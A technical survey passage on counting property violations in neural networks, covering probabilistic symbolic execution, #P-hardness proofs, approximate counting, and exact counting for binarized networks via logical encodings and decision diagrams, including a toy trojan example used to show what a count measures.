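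A tool can also stop before it has explored every path and still return a guaranteed interval. Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, do this with their tool SpaceScanner. It runs the network on concrete inputs, collects the path condition for each, and skips inputs whose path it has already seen. It computes bounds on the probability that a property holds, and the bounds tighten as it explores more paths. Converse and colleagues used it to analyse fairness, robustness and sensitivity. Pasareanu (2020), in *On the Probabilistic Analysis of Neural Networks*, applies the same approach to ACAS Xu in a case study.

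The running example shows how such an interval narrows. Suppose the first input follows the path where only the first neuron is active. Violations on this path cover 1/16 of the square, and 3/4 of the square is still unexplored, so the violation rate lies between 6.25% and 81.25%. Exploring the path with both neurons active narrows the interval to between 9.375% and 59.375%. The last two paths contain no violations, so exploring them lowers the upper end to 9.375%. The upper end would fall much more slowly in a network where each path covers only a tiny part of the region.

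In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues aim for exact counts. Quantized networks store their numbers with limited precision. Theirs use 8 bits, so every value is a multiple of 1/16 between −8 and 7.9375, and a region contains finitely many inputs. Their tool, VerQ2, counts the misclassified inputs in a region around a correctly classified example.

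Each neuron has three branches instead of two, because a sum that exceeds the largest storable value is capped at that value. To encode rounding, VerQ2 adds a new variable n for the rounded result, with the condition 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8, where e is the exact result in whole units. Exactly one n satisfies this for each e, so the new variables do not increase the count.

They make lattice-point counting much harder, probably because each one adds a dimension. LattE and a similar counter, Barvinok, failed to solve even simple path conditions from these networks within an hour. VerQ2 instead uses Z3, a general-purpose solver, to find one misclassified input, exclude it and search again until none is left. This works well when there are few misclassified inputs. If time runs out, the number found so far is a lower bound.

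Downing and colleagues tested VerQ2 on 16 networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. The networks had one to three hidden layers and at most 70 hidden neurons. For each network, they chose ten regions in which 11 of the inputs could vary by up to 0.2, and allowed 30 minutes per region.

| Result | Regions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, no misclassified inputs | 114 | 56 seconds |
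| Exact count, some misclassified inputs | 5 | 74 seconds |
| Lower bound on the number misclassified | 41 | 18 minutes |

A region in this set-up can contain about three billion inputs, and Downing and colleagues estimate that running the network on all of them would take around 22 hours. In one region, VerQ2 found exactly 374 misclassified inputs out of 2.95 billion, or one in 7.9 million. A random sample of 26,492 inputs, the size given by the Hoeffding calculation, would almost certainly include none of the 374.

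However, 114 of the 119 exact counts were zero, which a decision verifier for quantized networks could in principle have shown. Only five of the 160 tests produced an exact count above zero. The comparison with sampling is also less favourable to VerQ2 than it looks. Downing and colleagues ran Provero, a sampling-based method, for up to 30 minutes per region. In the regions that VerQ2 counted exactly, Provero narrowed the robust share to a range about 0.2 percentage points wide. By Hoeffding's bound, 2.65 million plain random samples give the same width with 99% confidence. At the speed implied by the 22-hour estimate, testing that many samples would take about a minute.

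The results show that the ranking of networks can depend on the region. Across 11 regions, one network kept the correct answer for 90.4% of inputs on average and another for 95.4%. Yet in one of those regions, the first misclassified 12 of 1,089 inputs and the second misclassified 273. Symbolic execution is unnecessary for a region that small, since the network can process all 1,089 inputs in a fraction of a second.

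### Why path explosion limits both methods

In the worst case, VerQ2 makes a number of solver calls proportional to 3ⁿ for a network with n hidden and output neurons. For 72 neurons, 3ⁿ is about 2 × 10³⁴. The actual number is far lower, because in a small region most neurons can take only one branch. Most of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of neuron states in an ACAS Xu network also never occur. With five inputs, the 50 neurons of the first layer can produce at most 2,369,936 activation patterns, the largest number of pieces into which 50 hyperplanes can cut five-dimensional space. But this limit is already more than 600 times the number of paths in the NASA software, and each of the five remaining layers can divide the pieces further.

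The techniques that made counting practical for ordinary programs also work poorly on neural networks. Slicing works because a typical branch depends on only a few inputs. In a fully connected network, nearly every neuron depends on every input, so there is nothing to drop, and there are few smaller counts to reuse. Filieri and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications may not help in the worst case but write that real software is far from it, whereas fully connected networks are close to it.

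*Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, addresses the same scaling problem in ordinary programs by sampling paths at random instead of exploring all of them, which gives up certainty. For networks, a tool can also keep the guarantee without listing paths, by bounding the output over many activation patterns at once.

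## Why counting violations is harder than finding one

Every counting method described so far gives up speed, certainty or exactness. Complexity theory, the study of how computing time grows with problem size, provides strong evidence that no algorithm can have all three in general.

### NP and #P

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula has a model, is in NP because the model itself is a certificate. It is also NP-complete, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

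The class #P contains the corresponding problems of counting certificates. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that #SAT is #P-complete.

A count of violations also shows whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding, and it can be much harder. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment if the formula joins clauses with "and" and each clause is an "or" of at most two variables or negated variables. Counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is still #P-complete, as Akmal and Williams (2021) note in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*.

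### Turning a formula into a binarized network

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-hard for binarized networks. Their proof turns any formula made of clauses into a network that accepts exactly the formula's models. Take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3)

and let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. The network has one neuron for each clause and one output neuron:

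- q1 = +1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise
- q2 = +1 if −x1 + x3 ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise
- y = +1 if q1 + q2 ≥ 2, and −1 otherwise

The sum x1 + x2 is −2 if both variables are false and at least 0 otherwise, so q1 is +1 exactly when the first clause holds. In q2, the weight −1 negates x1. The output neuron requires both clauses to hold.

| Value of x1 | When q1 is +1 | When q2 is +1 | Accepted values of (x2, x3) |
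|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (true) | always | only if x3 is true | (true, true) and (false, true) |
| −1 (false) | only if x2 is true | always | (true, true) and (true, false) |

The network accepts 4 of the 8 inputs. If a violation means y = +1, the number of violations equals the formula's model count. The same construction works for any number of clauses of any length. A clause with k literals (variables or negated variables) gets the threshold 2 − k, and the output neuron's threshold is the number of clauses. A fast algorithm for counting violations in binarized networks would therefore also count the models of formulas quickly, so the problem is #P-hard. It is also in #P whenever P and Q are quick to check, because we can then quickly check whether a given input is a violation.

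Baluta and colleagues' printed proof needs two corrections. Their threshold for a clause with k literals is −k, so even a clause with no true literal meets it. They also give every literal its own input, so x1 would enter the example network as two independent inputs, and the network would accept 9 of 16 input assignments. The count is right if the clauses share one input for each variable, or if P requires the copies of each variable to be equal.

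Duplicating the input variables is useful in a fully connected binarized network, where no weight can be zero. If each variable enters twice, a neuron can ignore a variable by giving its two copies the weights +1 and −1, which cancel.

### Counting for ReLU networks

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting is #P-complete for ReLU networks as well. They adapt the construction that Katz and colleagues used to show that the decision problem is NP-complete. With 0 for false and 1 for true, the output for a clause is 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its literals and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The network adds up the clause outputs, and a violation means that the total equals the number of clauses. For the example formula, this gives

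y = 2 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x3)

with a violation when y = 2. If every input is 0 or 1, there are four violations, as before.

The proof needs the inputs restricted to 0 and 1. This network violates the property whenever x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ x1, so (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is a violation, although Marzari and colleagues write that every violating input must consist of 0s and 1s. If each input can be 0, 1/2 or 1, then 10 of the 27 grid points are violations, and the violation rate by volume on the unit cube is 1/6, but neither figure gives the model count.

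The same flaw can make the network report a violation even when the formula is unsatisfiable. No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses (x1 or x2), (not x1 or x2), (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or not x2), but at (1/2, 1/2) the literals of each clause add up to 1, so the network reports a violation. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses this point to show that the simple construction fails on real-valued inputs. Its example omits the third clause, which makes the formula satisfiable, but the argument works with all four.

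Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude intermediate values with an extra group of neurons. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that this filter lets every value between 0 and 1 through, and they replace it with one that works. In their simplest version, the network for the example formula has a single hidden layer and computes

y = |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + |x3 − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x3)

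where each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons. On the unit cube, the absolute values add up to at most 3/2, and they reach 3/2 only at the corners. At a corner, each false clause subtracts 1. So y reaches 3/2 at exactly four points, the models of the formula. If a violation means y ≥ 3/2, the count is 4 on any grid that includes the corners, and also on the continuous cube. Counting is therefore #P-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The volume of this violation set is zero, so the argument does not cover volumes, but computing the exact volume of a single polytope is also #P-hard.

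Membership in #P also depends on the grid. A continuous region usually contains either no violating inputs or infinitely many, so counting them isn't useful. On a grid, every point has a short description, and running the network on it takes polynomial time. Marzari and colleagues do not spell out this half of the proof.

One input variable is enough to make counting hard if the network is deep. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) encodes an assignment as a single number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For the example formula, "all true" becomes 0.111 in base 4, or 21/64. A network with only three neurons per layer can extract the digits and check the clauses one by one. Counting the inputs on which it outputs zero is #P-complete if the inputs are restricted to the 2ⁿ numbers that encode assignments. Whether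 counting stays #P-hard over the whole interval from 0 to 1 is open for such narrow networks, although deciding whether a zero exists there is NP-complete with four neurons per layer.

### Do all NP-complete problems have hard counts?

Marzari and colleagues remark that the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not necessarily #P-complete. Whether this is right depends on which kinds of reduction are allowed.

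A parsimonious reduction turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with exactly the same number of solutions, as the construction of the networks above does. If every certificate of an NP-complete problem came in two copies, the number of certificates would always be even. The yes-or-no problem would be as hard as before, but no parsimonious reduction could turn a formula with exactly one model into an instance of it. The remark is therefore correct if reductions must be parsimonious.

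The usual definition of #P-hardness also allows an algorithm to process the count afterwards, for example by halving it. Nobody has proved that an exception exists under that definition. If every #P problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, all of them would count as #P-complete, because the reduction could solve the problem itself. Proving that an exception exists would therefore prove that some #P problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, which is a major open question.

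The counting problem also depends on the choice of certificate. For ReLU networks, a certificate can be a violating input or an activation pattern, which linear programming can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange use activation patterns because Katz and colleagues had not shown that a violating input always has a short description. In the two-neuron running example, two activation patterns contain violations, but the 101×101 grid has 1,001 violating points, so the same yes-or-no question leads to two different counts.

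### The gap between deciding and counting

NP is the first level of a larger family of problems called the polynomial hierarchy. A question in NP has the form "is there an x such that…?". The next level contains questions such as "is there a setting of the first two inputs for which the network is safe whatever the other inputs are?", which combines "there is" with "for all". Each further level adds another alternation between the two.

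Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy can be solved in polynomial time with a single call to a subroutine that solves a #P-complete problem. An exact counter is therefore powerful enough to handle problems with any fixed number of alternations of "there is" and "for all", while a SAT solver or complete verifier handles only the first level of the hierarchy.

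If an algorithm could compute every exact count with polynomially many calls to a SAT solver, then by Toda's theorem the same resources would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy's higher levels would add nothing, a collapse that complexity theorists consider unlikely. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter calls a complete verifier on smaller and smaller parts of the input region. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method of this kind can handle every network with polynomially many calls.

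Exact counting might remain harder than verification even if P = NP. Verification and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy would then take polynomial time, but nobody knows whether exact counting would.

### Estimates instead of exact counts

An (ε, δ) count allows a relative error, but computing one is still hard. However large ε is, the count distinguishes zero violations from one, so it decides satisfiability.

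Baluta and colleagues conclude that no fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme exists unless NP = RP. Such a scheme is a randomized algorithm that computes an (ε, δ) count in time polynomial in the problem size and 1/ε. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a fast randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and, when the correct answer is "yes", gives it at least half the time. An approximate counter could make mistakes in both directions, but an algorithm can avoid false "yes" answers by using the counter to fix the variables one at a time, always choosing a value that seems to leave at least one model, and answering "yes" only if the finished assignment satisfies the formula.

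Knowing that a violation exists does not make counting easier. We can add a switch and k extra inputs to the network for a formula F. With the switch on, the network accepts whenever F holds, regardless of the k extra inputs. With the switch off, it accepts only the input in which every other variable is true. The count is then 2ᵏ times the number of models of F, plus 1. For k = 10, it is 1 if F has no model and at least 1,025 otherwise, so an estimate within a factor of 32 would decide whether F has a model. With larger k, much cruder estimates would also decide this.

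Counting is difficult when violations are extremely rare. If the violation rate is at least 1%, for example, random sampling can estimate it within a small factor, since the number of samples needed is proportional to 1 divided by the rate. In the construction above, the rate can be as low as one input in 2ⁿ⁺¹¹ for a formula with n variables and k = 10.

Using a SAT solver as a subroutine makes it feasible to bound the relative error of a count. Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomized algorithm can compute an (ε, δ) count in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Modern approximate counters also rely on random hash functions, but they use a real SAT solver as the subroutine. The solver can take exponential time on some formulas, so these counters can too. Still, approximate counting needs little more than the ability to solve NP problems,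 while exact counting appears to be harder than every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

An additive error bound is the easiest guarantee to achieve, since Hoeffding's bound shows that plain random sampling needs few samples to do so. This is consistent with the hardness results, because such an estimate cannot distinguish a very small violation rate from zero.

Random sampling estimates the integral of a network's output using only the outputs themselves, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) shows that no algorithm can improve on this exponent for all ReLU networks with three hidden layers, even with access to every weight. The result assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds roughly that no algorithm solves satisfiability faster than trying every assignment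 when clauses are long.

To prove this, Feischl and colleagues turn a formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no satisfying assignment and has an integral clearly above zero if it has one. An algorithm that approximated integrals too quickly would therefore solve satisfiability too quickly. Networks with one hidden layer have fast integration algorithms, but these compute the average output, while a violation rate is the share of inputs on which the output crosses a threshold. The one-hidden-layer network with exactly four violations shows that counting is still hard for such networks.

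### Is the rate above a threshold?

An engineer may only need to know whether the violation rate is at least some tolerated value p. This is a yes-or-no question, but in general it is as hard as exact counting.

PP is the class of problems that ask whether at least half of all candidate certificates are valid. Deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula with clauses of any length is PP-complete. An algorithm that answers such questions can also recover the exact count, as Akmal and Williams explain. To ask whether a formula F with n variables has at least s models, build a formula G on the same variables with exactly 2ⁿ − s models, and add a new variable z that selects between the two. The combined formula

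(z or F) and (not z or G)

has as many models as F and G together, out of 2ⁿ⁺¹ assignments. At least half of the assignments satisfy it exactly when F has at least s models.

The example formula has three variables, so half of the 16 assignments is 8. For s = 4, G has 4 models and the total is 4 + 4 = 8, so the answer is "yes". For s = 5, G has 3 models and the total is 7, so the answer is "no". The count is therefore 4. Binary search over the possible counts needs at most four such questions.

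The clause neurons of a binarized network can handle clauses of any length, so the threshold question is PP-complete for these networks, even at a threshold of one half. But if every clause in a formula has at most k literals for some fixed k, an algorithm by Akmal and Williams decides in linear time whether at least a fixed fraction of the assignments satisfies the formula.

For example, suppose every clause has two literals and the threshold is one half. Each clause holds for at most 3/4 of all assignments. If three clauses share no variables, at most (3/4)³, or 42%, of assignments satisfy all three, so the answer is "no". Otherwise, the algorithm can choose at most two clauses that share no variables, such that every other clause shares a variable with them. The chosen clauses have at most four variables, which can be set in at most 16 ways. Each setting leaves clauses with a single literal,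 whose models are easy to count.

The algorithm works only when the threshold is a fixed fraction of all assignments. Deciding whether a formula with n variables and three-literal clauses has more than 2^(n/3) models is still PP-complete. That threshold is a fraction 2^(−2n/3) of all assignments, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Safety tolerances are also often very small, so the algorithm may not apply to them.

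The result also exposes a gap in the proof by Bournez and colleagues that it is PP-complete to decide whether a network with three neurons per layer outputs zero on more than half of the encoded assignments. The proof relies on the corresponding problem for formulas with three-literal clauses being PP-complete, but Akmal and Williams solve that problem in polynomial time. The claim about networks may still be true.

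In practice, it is easy to decide whether the violation rate exceeds a threshold if the two are not close. For example, sampling quickly shows that a rate of 3% is above a threshold of 1%. The decision is hard when the rate is very near the threshold, or when the threshold is so small that samples contain no violations.

### Counting linear regions

Several exact methods go through the linear regions of a ReLU network and add up the violations in each, but Stargalla and colleagues show that even the number of regions is hard to compute. They find six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some require the same neurons to be active throughout the region, while others only require the network to compute the same linear function.

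For a network with one hidden layer, deciding whether there is more than one region takes polynomial time under all six definitions, but counting the regions is #P-hard. The proof starts from a set of hyperplanes through the origin, given by wᵢ·x = 0, and the problem of counting the pieces into which they cut the space, which is #P-complete. Assign one ReLU neuron to each hyperplane and add the outputs:

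f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

One can choose the signs of the weight vectors so that all the neurons are active at the same input. The function then has a different slope on each piece, so its regions match the pieces one to one under every definition of a region.

For networks with three or more hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues turn a formula with n variables into a network that has 2ⁿ small regions around each model of the formula, plus one region where the output is zero. If regions are the largest connected open sets on which the function is linear, a formula with k models gives exactly 1 + k·2ⁿ regions. The example formula gives 1 + 4·8 = 33, while a formula without models gives 1. Even estimating the number of regions within a factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is therefore NP-hard. A tool that enumerates regions thus has no fast way to predict their number reliably for every network.

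### Quantised networks

Hardware stores numbers with limited precision, so proofs for exact arithmetic might not apply to it. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study the decision problem for networks that use limited-precision numbers. As in exact arithmetic, the problem is NP-complete if P and Q consist of linear inequalities.

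Henzinger and colleagues had earlier proved that one version of verification for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggested that quantisation makes verification harder. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in the polynomial hierarchy and all exact counting problems in #P. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to the properties in that version, which could refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs.

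Even with properties about bits, the problem remains NP-complete if the weights already have the target precision. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the weights are exact and the number format is specified separately. A format width of a million bits takes only seven decimal digits to write down, but a single input in that format has a million bits, which is too long for a short certificate. This version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Its exact complexity for general floating-point numbers is open.

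Alsmann and colleagues do not treat counting, but part of the answer follows from the constructions above. If the weights already have the target precision, every input is short and quick to check, so counting violations is in #P. It is also #P-hard, because the network that Sälzer and Lange build from a formula uses only small whole numbers and halves, which a modest number format can represent exactly. The 8-bit networks that Downing and colleagues analysed are an example of this case.

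### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness proofs build networks by hand from logical formulas. Under the usual assumptions, they show that no fast algorithm works for every network, but they don't show that trained networks are hard to analyse.

Restricting the architecture does not remove the worst cases. Sälzer and Lange prove that the decision problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They correctly add that real networks easily meet such conditions, but this only places trained networks in a class that contains some hard cases, and a given trained network could still be easy to verify.

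The size of the network also matters, because hardness describes how computation time grows with size. If the number of inputs and layers is fixed, the number of activation patterns grows only polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. For an ACAS Xu network, the bound of 2,369,936 pieces per layer gives at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ patterns over all six layers, which is far too many to list. A polynomial-time guarantee can therefore still be useless in practice.

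Experiments are a better guide to how hard counting is for particular networks. Baluta and colleagues tested their approximate counter on 1,056 formulas from binarized networks with up to 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues, however, had not finished after 24 hours on a small ReLU network with five inputs.

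## Binarized networks as formulas with the same number of solutions

Counting the inputs on which a binarized network violates a property is #P-hard in the worst case, but tools can count them exactly for some networks. They translate the network and the property into a logical formula or a decision diagram with exactly one solution for each violating input. A verifier that only checks whether a violation exists does not need the number of solutions to match.

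### From a neuron to a cardinality constraint

Most binarized networks rescale each neuron's weighted sum before comparing it with zero. This step, batch normalisation, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. Training fixes all four numbers. Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron with three inputs, each +1 or −1, weights of +1, a bias of −2, μ = −0.37, σ = 1, α = 0.8 and γ = 2. It outputs +1 when

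0.8·(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

which simplifies to x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87. Now let each input be 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1. Every old value is twice the new one minus 1, so the condition becomes x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 1.065. The sum is a whole number, so it has to be at least 2:

x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 ⇔ v1 = 1

Here v1 is the neuron's output, also written as 0 or 1. The left side is a cardinality constraint, which states that at least k of a list of literals are true. An input with weight −1 appears as "not x". For a neuron with n inputs, bias b and positive α, the threshold k is (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2, rounded up. If α is negative, the inequality reverses, which is equivalent to negating every literal and adjusting k.

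Rounding up does not change the neuron's output, because any value above 1 and up to 2 would give the same neuron. The bias and the four batch-normalisation numbers therefore affect the output only through one whole number.

The output layer also reduces to cardinality constraints. A digit classifier computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. When two classes are compared, a hidden neuron with the same weight for both cancels, and any other neuron's two weights differ by exactly 2, so the comparison again checks a count of true literals against a threshold. Each class needs nine such comparisons, so the output layer needs 90.

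### Why preserving satisfiability is not enough

Most counters accept only clauses joined by "and". Writing a cardinality constraint in this form without using exponentially many clauses requires helper variables. Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, encodes a circuit that sorts the literals so that the true ones come first. At least k literals are true exactly when the circuit's k-th output is true.

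The smallest case is x1 + x3 ≥ 2. The circuit is a single comparator with outputs y1 and y2, and its clauses amount to three rules:

- if y1 is true, then x1 or x3 is true
- if y2 is true, then x1 is true
- if y2 is true, then x3 is true

The constraint also requires y2 to be true, which forces x1 = x3 = 1. But no rule fixes y1, so the clauses have two models while the constraint has one. The clauses and the constraint are equisatisfiable, meaning that one has a model exactly when the other does. This is enough for SAT solving, but with twenty such free variables, a plain model count would count one input more than a million times. Dividing out the surplus does not work in general, because the number of free helper variables can differ from input to input.

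Baluta and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, equi-witnessability. Let φ be a formula over some variables t, and let ψ be its encoding, which uses t and some helper variables. The two are equi-witnessable if

1. every model of φ extends to a model of ψ, by some choice of the helper variables, and
2. every model of ψ is a model of φ once the helper variables are dropped.

The projected count of ψ onto t then equals the model count of φ. If we drop the helper variables from all models of ψ and remove duplicates, the second condition ensures that everything left is a model of φ, and the first ensures that no model of φ is missing. In the comparator example, dropping y1 and y2 leaves the single assignment x1 = x3 = 1, so the projected count is 1.

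Baluta and colleagues prove the condition for clauses that encode a constraint which must hold. A hidden neuron's constraint may hold or fail, so its encoding must work in both directions. Suppose we used the three rules above for a neuron with output y2 but no longer required y2 to be true. The formula would then allow y2 to be false for the input x1 = x3 = 1, although the real neuron outputs 1. If a violation meant "the neuron outputs 0", we would wrongly count this input as one, and projection would not remove it. One remedy is to add clauses that require at least one of x1 and x3 to be 0 when the output is 0.

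Conjunction also preserves equi-witnessability, so a tool can encode the neurons and the property separately and join the results with "and". Suppose ψ1 encodes φ1, ψ2 encodes φ2, and the two encodings share no helper variables. A model of both φ1 and φ2 extends to a model of ψ1 and to a model of ψ2. These two models agree on the original variables and have separate helper variables, so they combine into one model of both encodings. Conversely, dropping the helper variables from a model of both encodings leaves a model of both φ1 and φ2.

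The encodings must use separate helpers because sharing one can change the number of models. For example, "a and h" is a valid encoding of a, and "b and not h" is a valid encoding of b, both with h as the helper. Their conjunction has no model, although "a and b" has one.

Hidden-neuron variables such as v1 appear in the formulas of two layers, but they count as original variables here. Each input determines them uniquely, so they add no extra solutions either. Only the helper variables inside the sorting circuits make projection necessary, and there are many of them. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, NPAQ's formula has about 718,000 variables and 1.3 million clauses.

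Some solvers avoid the circuits and work on cardinality constraints directly. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* describes one such SAT solver. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe another in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*. For each neuron, it tracks how many literals are true and how many are not yet assigned. For the neuron in the worked example, if v1 is true and x1 is false, the solver immediately infers that x2 and x3 are true. On 125 robustness questions without a violation, their solver settled every one within 500 seconds, while a leading SAT solver that worked on the clauses settled 77. They also built an approximate counter on top of their solver.

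### A trojan in a three-input network

A trojan attack changes a network so that inputs containing a chosen pattern, the trigger, receive a class the attacker wants. Baluta and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has five hidden neurons, of which the worked neuron is the first:

- v1: x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2
- v2: x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 1
- v3: (not x1) + x2 + x3 ≥ 1
- v4: x1 + x2 + (not x3) ≥ 1
- v5: (not x1) + (not x2) + x3 ≥ 1

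The output y is 1 when all five neurons output 1. The paper prints two versions of v5, and only the one used here fits its table of outputs. P is the trigger, x3 = 1, so the region has four inputs. Q is the output the attacker wants, y = 0.

The attacker tries two changes. Attack 1 removes all inputs from v2, v3 and v4 and fixes their outputs at 1. Attack 2 removes x2 from v1, which leaves x1 + x3 ≥ 2.

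| Input (x1, x2, x3) | y, original | y, attack 1 | y, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs with y = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Attack 1 changes nine weights but does not increase the count. Neurons v2, v3 and v4 each rule out one input with a single 1, and v1 already rules out those inputs. Attack 2 changes one weight and doubles the count from one to two, so the rate on triggered inputs rises from 25% to 50%. A decision verifier would report SAT for all three networks.

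The second attack works only because the paper leaves the threshold of v1 at 2. If we drop x2 from the worked neuron but keep the same bias and batch-normalisation numbers, the condition becomes x1 + x3 ≥ 0.565, so the threshold falls to 1. The network's outputs then do not change, and the count stays at one. For the attack to work, the attacker must change the bias as well. Dropping x2 also means setting its weight to zero, which a strictly binarized network does not allow, so the example shows what a count measures but not how a realistic attack would proceed.

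### Counting with a decision diagram

In the other approach, the hard step is building a data structure on which counting is easy. A binary decision diagram represents a yes-or-no function as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one edge for "true" and one for "false". Following the edges for a given input leads to one of two end points, accept or reject. The variables appear in the same order on every path, and nodes that behave identically are merged.

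Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, build such diagrams directly from cardinality constraints. While reading the literals in order, one only needs to know how many have been true so far, so the diagram needs one node for each combination of position and running total. For x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2 there are four nodes:

| Node | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| A: test x1 | go to B | go to C |
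| B: test x2, one true so far | accept | go to D |
| C: test x2, none true so far | go to D | reject |
| D: test x3, one true so far | accept | reject |

For n inputs and a threshold of k, the diagram has k·(n − k + 1) nodes plus the two end points. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, that is 2,552 in total, although the constraint covers 2¹⁰⁰ possible input assignments.

Counting takes one pass from the end points back to the start. "Accept" gets the value 1, "reject" gets 0, and every other node gets the average of the two nodes it leads to. D gets 1/2, B gets 3/4, C gets 1/4, and A gets 1/2. The value at A is the share of inputs that the diagram accepts, which here is 4 of 8. Each node takes one addition and one halving no matter how many paths run through it, so the time grows with the number of nodes, not the number of inputs.

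The tool represents a layer by building a diagram for each neuron that relates the layer's inputs to that neuron's output, then joining these diagrams with "and". It composes two layers by joining their diagrams and removing the hidden variables between them with a "there exists" operation. This does not change the number of inputs counted, because each input produces exactly one set of hidden values. The result is one diagram per output class. For the original three-input network, the diagram for y = 1 has three nodes, because the five hidden neurons together compute "x3 and (x1 or x2)".

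Zhang and colleagues also begin with a diagram of the input region and pass it through the network, so each layer's diagram covers only values that the previous layer can produce. The region is usually a Hamming ball, the set of all images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels. Membership in the ball is itself a cardinality constraint, since at least n − r of the n pixels must stay the same.

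### Where the diagrams explode

A diagram for one neuron needs only one running total, while a diagram for a layer needs the totals for all its neurons at once. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and 64 inputs. After the diagram has read 32 inputs, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible settings of those inputs, and many lead to different combinations of the ten totals. Each combination needs its own node unless later inputs make the differences irrelevant. The order of the variables can greatly affect the diagram's size, but finding the best order is NP-hard.

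Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, extended the tool under the name BNNQuanalyst and added parallel computation. Size quickly became a problem in their tests on the full input space. A network with 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons needed 153 million nodes, which took about three hours to build on one core and under two minutes with 39 parallel workers. For a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons, the computation did not finish in eight hours, even with 39 workers.

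Small regions are much easier if the tool passes the region through the network and considers only the values it can reach. For a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, and a region with up to two changed pixels, construction took 0.42 seconds on one worker. Without the restriction to reachable values, construction timed out after eight hours. In the 2021 tests, BDD4BNN finished all 80 cases with up to four changed pixels, 75 of 80 with five and 48 of 80 with six.

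The largest networks had 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Most were poor classifiers by current standards, partly because the researchers shrank the images and reduced them to black and white. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 75% for the network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons and 87% for the largest.

### Comparison with approximate counting

NPAQ uses an approximate counter, whose estimates have an (ε, δ) guarantee, while the diagrams give exact counts. The table shows results for both tools on the 75% network, averaged over 30 images. Here, an image in the region is adversarial if the network classifies it differently from the original.

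| Pixels that may change | Images in the region | Adversarial images (exact) | Diagram nodes | BNNQuanalyst, one core | NPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 5,051 | 882 | 2,115 | 0.8 s | 317 s |
| up to 3 | 166,751 | 35,587 | 42,545 | 22 s | 1,143 s |
| up to 4 | 4,087,976 | 996,677 | 625,142 | 707 s | 4,090 s |

Building the diagram takes nearly all the time. In the last row, the counting pass took 1.4 of the 707 seconds. The exact method's lead also shrinks as the region grows, from a factor of 400 to about 6. Over all 360 tests on four networks, NPAQ ran out of time on 66 and BNNQuanalyst on none.

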